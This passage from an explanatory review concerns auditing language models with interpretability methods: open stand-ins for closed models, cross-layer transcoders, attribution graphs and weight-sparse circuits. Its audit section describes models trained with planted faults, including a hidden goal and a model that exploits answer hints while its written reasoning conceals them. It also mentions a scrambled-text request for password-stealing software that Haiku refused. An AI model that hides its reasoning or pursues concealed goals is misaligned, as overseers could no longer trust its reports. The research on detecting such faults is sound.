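Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models: four from Meta's Llama family, four from Alibaba's Qwen family, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran five on their own hardware and the other six, including three Llamas whose weights are public, through interfaces. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true/false questions about short passages. They also used WinoGrande, in which models choose which of two options fills a blank; ANLI, in which models judge whether one statement follows from another; and RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. The table shows the median r² over pairs of models for BoolQ and WinoGrande. For ANLI and RACE, which have more than two possible answers, it shows a related measure whose values can't be compared with r².

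| Test | Prediction | Attribution | Attention | Attention as a predictor of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, removing sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, removing words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| ANLI, first round | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.949 | 0.016 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.044 |

Models with similar predictions or similar internals can still have different attributions. The attention result is the most striking, because measuring attention requires access to a model's internals. The models attend to the same sentences, but this is almost no help in determining which way a sentence shifts the answer.

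Attributions can be negative but attention can't, so a fairer test compares attention with the size of the attributions, ignoring their sign. On this test, attention explains about 20% of the variation in another model's attributions. Some of that comes from the question itself, which gets a lot of attention and always matters. Among passage sentences alone, attention explains 12% to 14%, while the size of the internal change, ‖Δz‖, explains 42.5%. An open model's internals can therefore suggest how much a sentence matters to a closed model, but not the direction of its effect.

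The fidelity figures for prediction and attribution are not on a common scale, which undercuts the summary that models agree on answers and disagree on reasons. Chlenski and colleagues note that on BoolQ, most models give high log-odds when the right answer is "true" and low ones when it is "false", so any two competent models will have a high r² for prediction simply because both know the answers. Among questions whose answer is "true", they report that median prediction fidelity drops to 0.498, close to the 0.428 for attribution. Among those that both models also get right, prediction fidelity is 0.214, below the 0.559 for attribution.

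Attribution fidelity is low even without that comparison. A score of 0.451 means that more than half of the variation in one model's attributions is unrelated to the other's. Random variation between runs explains very little of this, because even the noisiest pair of models could have reached 0.913. Any two models that give the same answers could score about 0.175 without either one depending on what a particular sentence says.

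### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

These medians hide large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues measured how often the same passage sentence most influenced the answers of both GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-14B, its best open stand-in. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. The two models matched on 82% of questions in the top third and 47% of the rest. Chance would give 29% in the top third, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question gives 63%.

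The ranking uses only the open model, so an auditor can apply it before paying for any queries. Qwen's confidence in its answer can't replace the ranking, because for all six hosted models, including GPT-4o, the match was no better on the questions where Qwen was most confident.

The method worked mainly for "true" answers, which are usually supported by one sentence. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which removing sentences cannot reveal.

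The more serious limit for an auditor is that a stand-in is less useful for explaining mistakes it doesn't share. When a hosted model answered wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, the two models shared 66% to 80% of their top third of sentences. When Qwen answered correctly instead, the overlap was 40% to 49%, no better than on the remaining questions. A more capable stand-in makes fewer of the closed model's mistakes, so it can be used to explain fewer of them.

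### Cheap proxies with a screening test

Liu and colleagues report better results, partly because they avoid such cases. They use small open models to explain expensive ones, but screen each small model first. They generate LIME or SHAP explanations from both models for up to 50 inputs on which their answers match. The small model passes if its explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's, with 99% confidence. They then use it only for inputs where the two answers match, and use the expensive model to explain the rest.

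In tests on 12 models, 98.9% of the small models that passed actually met the standard. The saving on GPT-4o was up to 88%. The explanations were also useful in practice. Liu and colleagues planted misleading examples in GPT-4o's prompts, then removed the examples that a small model's explanations marked as harmful. Accuracy at judging film reviews recovered to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% after random deletions.

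Liu and colleagues also define fidelity more leniently, as the share of altered inputs on which the explanation predicts the expensive model's answer. If most alterations leave the answer unchanged, an explanation that picks the wrong words can still score well. Chlenski and colleagues compare the size and direction of every effect, which is much harder to match. Liu and colleagues expect small models to be worse proxies on tasks that need difficult reasoning, where more inputs would need direct explanations.

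### What an auditor can infer

High prediction fidelity means that the closed model will probably give the same answers as the open one on similar questions. It is also a good way to choose a stand-in, since the pairs of models with the highest prediction fidelity on BoolQ generally had the highest attribution fidelity too (a rank correlation of 0.94). However, it does not justify any claim about why the closed model gives its answers.

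High attribution fidelity supports a claim about which parts of the input matter, but only for the kind of change the auditor tested. When Chlenski and colleagues rewrote the prompt's instructions instead of deleting sentences, the r² between GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's predictions was still about 0.84, but the r² between the shifts caused by the new instructions was below 0.1. A stand-in that responds like the closed model when evidence is deleted may respond quite differently to a new instruction.

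To measure attribution fidelity, the auditor also has to remove sentences from the closed model's prompts. This gives the real attributions for those prompts, so the auditor doesn't need a stand-in for them. An open model is useful for extending the result to prompts that would cost too much to test, or for looking at internals.

Outsiders cannot measure mechanistic fidelity to a closed model, because that requires access to the internals of both the stand-in and the closed model. High mechanistic fidelity among open models is weak evidence that a closed model works the same way. Outsiders can measure at most cross-level fidelity, which so far supports only rough claims about how much a sentence in a passage matters.

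Chlenski and colleagues tested only questions with fixed answers, while most people use language models to write text. Removing a sentence can leave a prompt unlike the model's usual input, so part of the effect may come from that oddness. The closed model can also change without notice. Gemini gave identical results in five repeat runs, but its attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from two months earlier.

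Even a perfect stand-in would not be readable. An auditor can download all 14 billion parameters of Qwen 2.5-14B without learning what they do. The auditor also needs a simpler account of the open model, either a surrogate of its outputs or readable replacements for its inner parts, and that account has its own fidelity gap. If the account agrees with the open model on 90% of answers, and the open model agrees with the closed one on 90%, the account may agree with the closed model on as few as 80%.

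## Language models: readable replacements for a network's inner parts

To make a language model's internals readable, researchers build surrogates for its layers that imitate the model's intermediate steps as well as its answers. Building them requires the model's weights, so only the company that owns a closed model can do it.

### Activations, features and transcoders

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information between tokens, and blocks of artificial neurons, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, process it at each token. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs. Most neurons are active for a mixture of unrelated topics, perhaps because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

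Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that a person can name, such as "this number ends in 6". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains a second network, the transcoder, to produce the same output as an MLP block when given the same input. The transcoder has a very large number of units, each of which is a feature, but only a few can be active at a time.

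At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. If x is the input at a layer, the feature activations a and the predicted MLP output ŷ are

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ at layer ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k up to ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and the W's are learned weights. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the real output, plus a penalty on active features. This is the usual distillation formula, with the network's MLP outputs as the teacher's outputs.

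They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic's newer models far surpass. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

People then name the features, mostly by reading passages in which each one is active. These names can be wrong, even in simple addition. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "6 + 9".

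### How often the replacement predicts the same word

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers, much as AsymMirai kept Mirai's encoder. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases.

The test was deliberately hard, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the many words any competent model would guess. But errors also accumulate, as they can when a distilled tree drives a car off the road, because a small mistake in an early layer gives later features inputs that did not occur in training.

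Two studies report much higher agreement. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested replacements on the prompts it was going to analyse. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gave its transcoders the easier task of supplying only the difference between a base model and a reasoning model made from it.

| Study | Original model | Test text | Same next token |
|---|---|---|---|
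| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | Uncertain but correctly predicted tokens | 50% |
| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | 0.6 billion parameters | The study's own prompts | 98.7% |
| *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* | 7 billion parameters | Text sampled from the model | 86.4% to 90.8% |

In the last study, the base model alone agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8% of tokens. These figures are not directly comparable.

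### Error terms

A surrogate that predicts a different word from the original can't explain the original's prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local" replacement for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt, record its attention patterns and hold them fixed in the replacement. At each layer they also add an error term, the original's MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. These changes make the local replacement's output exactly the same as the original's.

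As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the local version behaves identically to the original model only on the input it was made for. Suppose an MLP output is 10 and the active features account for 7 of it. An error term of 3 makes up the difference. On another prompt, the output might be 4, with the features supplying 5. Reusing the old error term would give 8, so this prompt needs an error term of −1.

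The exact match is no evidence that the features are right, because an error term of 10 would have produced the same match even if the features had contributed nothing.

It matters how much of the answer depends on the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, which links the prompt's tokens to the active features and the features to the predicted word. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so they influence the answer but the graph doesn't explain where they come from. The researchers call what the error terms hide "dark matter".

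Two scores measure this. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt instead of to an error term. If a tenth of the input at every step comes from error terms, completeness is 90%, but after five steps only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence traces back to the prompt. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports scores close to this example for the best transcoder it compared, with completeness of 90% and a replacement score of 62%.

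The unexplained part can be largest where an auditor most needs an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, presumably because the transcoder had been trained on little text like that. The graph therefore couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

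Fixing the attention patterns causes another blind spot. Haiku correctly answered B to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed the answer coming from a feature for text following "(b)", but not how the model had picked 1945, because that step ran through attention.

### Interventions on the original network

Because the local replacement matches the original model by construction, Ameisen and colleagues test its explanation on the original model. They change a feature's activation, feed the changed contribution into the network, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

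For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph contained one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path shut down, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, since the tens digit was unchanged and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but it gave 91, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.

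Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. When the original model and the local replacement were disturbed in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

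These checks are easier to pass than they sound. With attention fixed, a direct link between two features is almost certain to be confirmed, so only the indirect effects really test the graph. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, chose the layer where the change had the most effect, and often had to push features well below zero to alter the answer. They describe the validation as very coarse, and it supports the broad outline of a graph much better than its individual links.

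### Shortcuts in the surrogate

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs using a different method from the layer's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the result of a one-week research sprint, tested this on a small logic network whose workings were already known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the network's multi-step chains with a sum of single steps.

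The penalty on active features encourages this. Suppose a model converts "Copenhagen" to "Denmark" in one layer and "Denmark" to "Danish" in the next. A cross-layer feature for Copenhagen can contribute to both outputs directly, so the transcoder needs one active feature instead of two. The transcoder still predicts the same word, but an auditor would wrongly conclude from it that blocking "Denmark" would not stop the model from answering "Danish". The same work found preliminary signs of this problem in real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

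Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar on a prompt about capital cities. Single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but they acknowledge that it may be less faithful.

Memorisation is another shortcut. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a layer that computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If the input 5 came up very often in training, a transcoder could store the answer 5. It would be right at 5, but it would still output 5 when the input was 5.1. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, which penalises the transcoder if small changes in the input affect its output differently from the layer's.

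Existing transcoders do poorly on that comparison. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured a similarity of only about 0.3 out of 1 on Google's Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied one of the model's own neurons. The other features alone reached about 0.05.

Those other features also depended heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a million-feature transcoder twice, from different random starting points, and only about 22,000 features appeared in both versions. An auditor would therefore have seen largely different features depending on which version they used.

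They then tried a much simpler replacement, keeping only the most active neurons in each layer and training one linear correction to the result. This matched the original's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less well. So part of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct has little effect on what the model writes. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders, but they did not use such a correction.

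Transcoders still did better at detecting narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases. The study mainly covered single-layer transcoders, on models of at most 27 billion parameters, so it provides only limited evidence about Anthropic's cross-layer design.

### Models trained with most weights at zero

Rudin's advice was to train a readable model from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this with small language models for Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

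The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level, and called what was left the circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head copied that information to the end of the string. The circuit did the task almost perfectly without the rest of the model, and removing circuits like this one severely damaged performance.

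Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to find a flaw that nobody had planted. The model determined whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence of understanding than an agreement rate, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure before they saw it.

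Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the strongest dense ones. For a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it less capable, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. By comparison, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for a dense model with 9 billion parameters takes about 3,800 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 chip.

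Even single weights seem to be readable at this scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models.

### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model trained by itself has no teacher, so it is not a surrogate. To make a surrogate, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside bridges to an existing dense model. Each bridge converts the dense model's activations at one point into the sparse model's, and back again. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's output.

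To test the bridges, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then converted the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they made a line ending in "return True" look like one beginning with "while". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

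These are two hand-picked signals in four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The sparse model was also trained on ordinary code, so it may resemble the dense model partly because both were trained on Python.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid using a second model. They object that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it hard to know which weights to edit or how the network will behave on new kinds of text. They instead split the network's own weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original matrices. Only a few pieces should matter on any input, and training checks this by removing the others in whatever combination does the most damage. They used these pieces to edit a model's behaviour by hand, but that model had only 67 million parameters.

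### Use in audits

Most published attempts to find faults this way have used models with planted faults. Anthropic's companion study to *Circuit Tracing* included a model with a hidden goal. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. It scored 98% with hints and 38% without, and its written reasoning never mentioned using one. They then applied transcoders made for the unmodified model to see whether the altered model's activations would look anomalous. That approach needs a trusted earlier version of the model, which an outside auditor may not have.

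Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made its method available for public models, so outsiders can at least practise using it. One commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* wanted to see the method tried in hard auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw and another tries to find it.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) argues that reading a model's written reasoning is useful now but could stop working, whereas explaining its mechanism relies on fewer assumptions. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves a particular behaviour, such as deception or refusal. An auditor could then study that behaviour without explaining the entire model.

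Complex behaviour may not have a short explanation. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that seemed simple, and interpreting each one took about a day of a researcher's time. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in stronger models to be extremely large even if the method works, and think other AI systems may have to interpret them.
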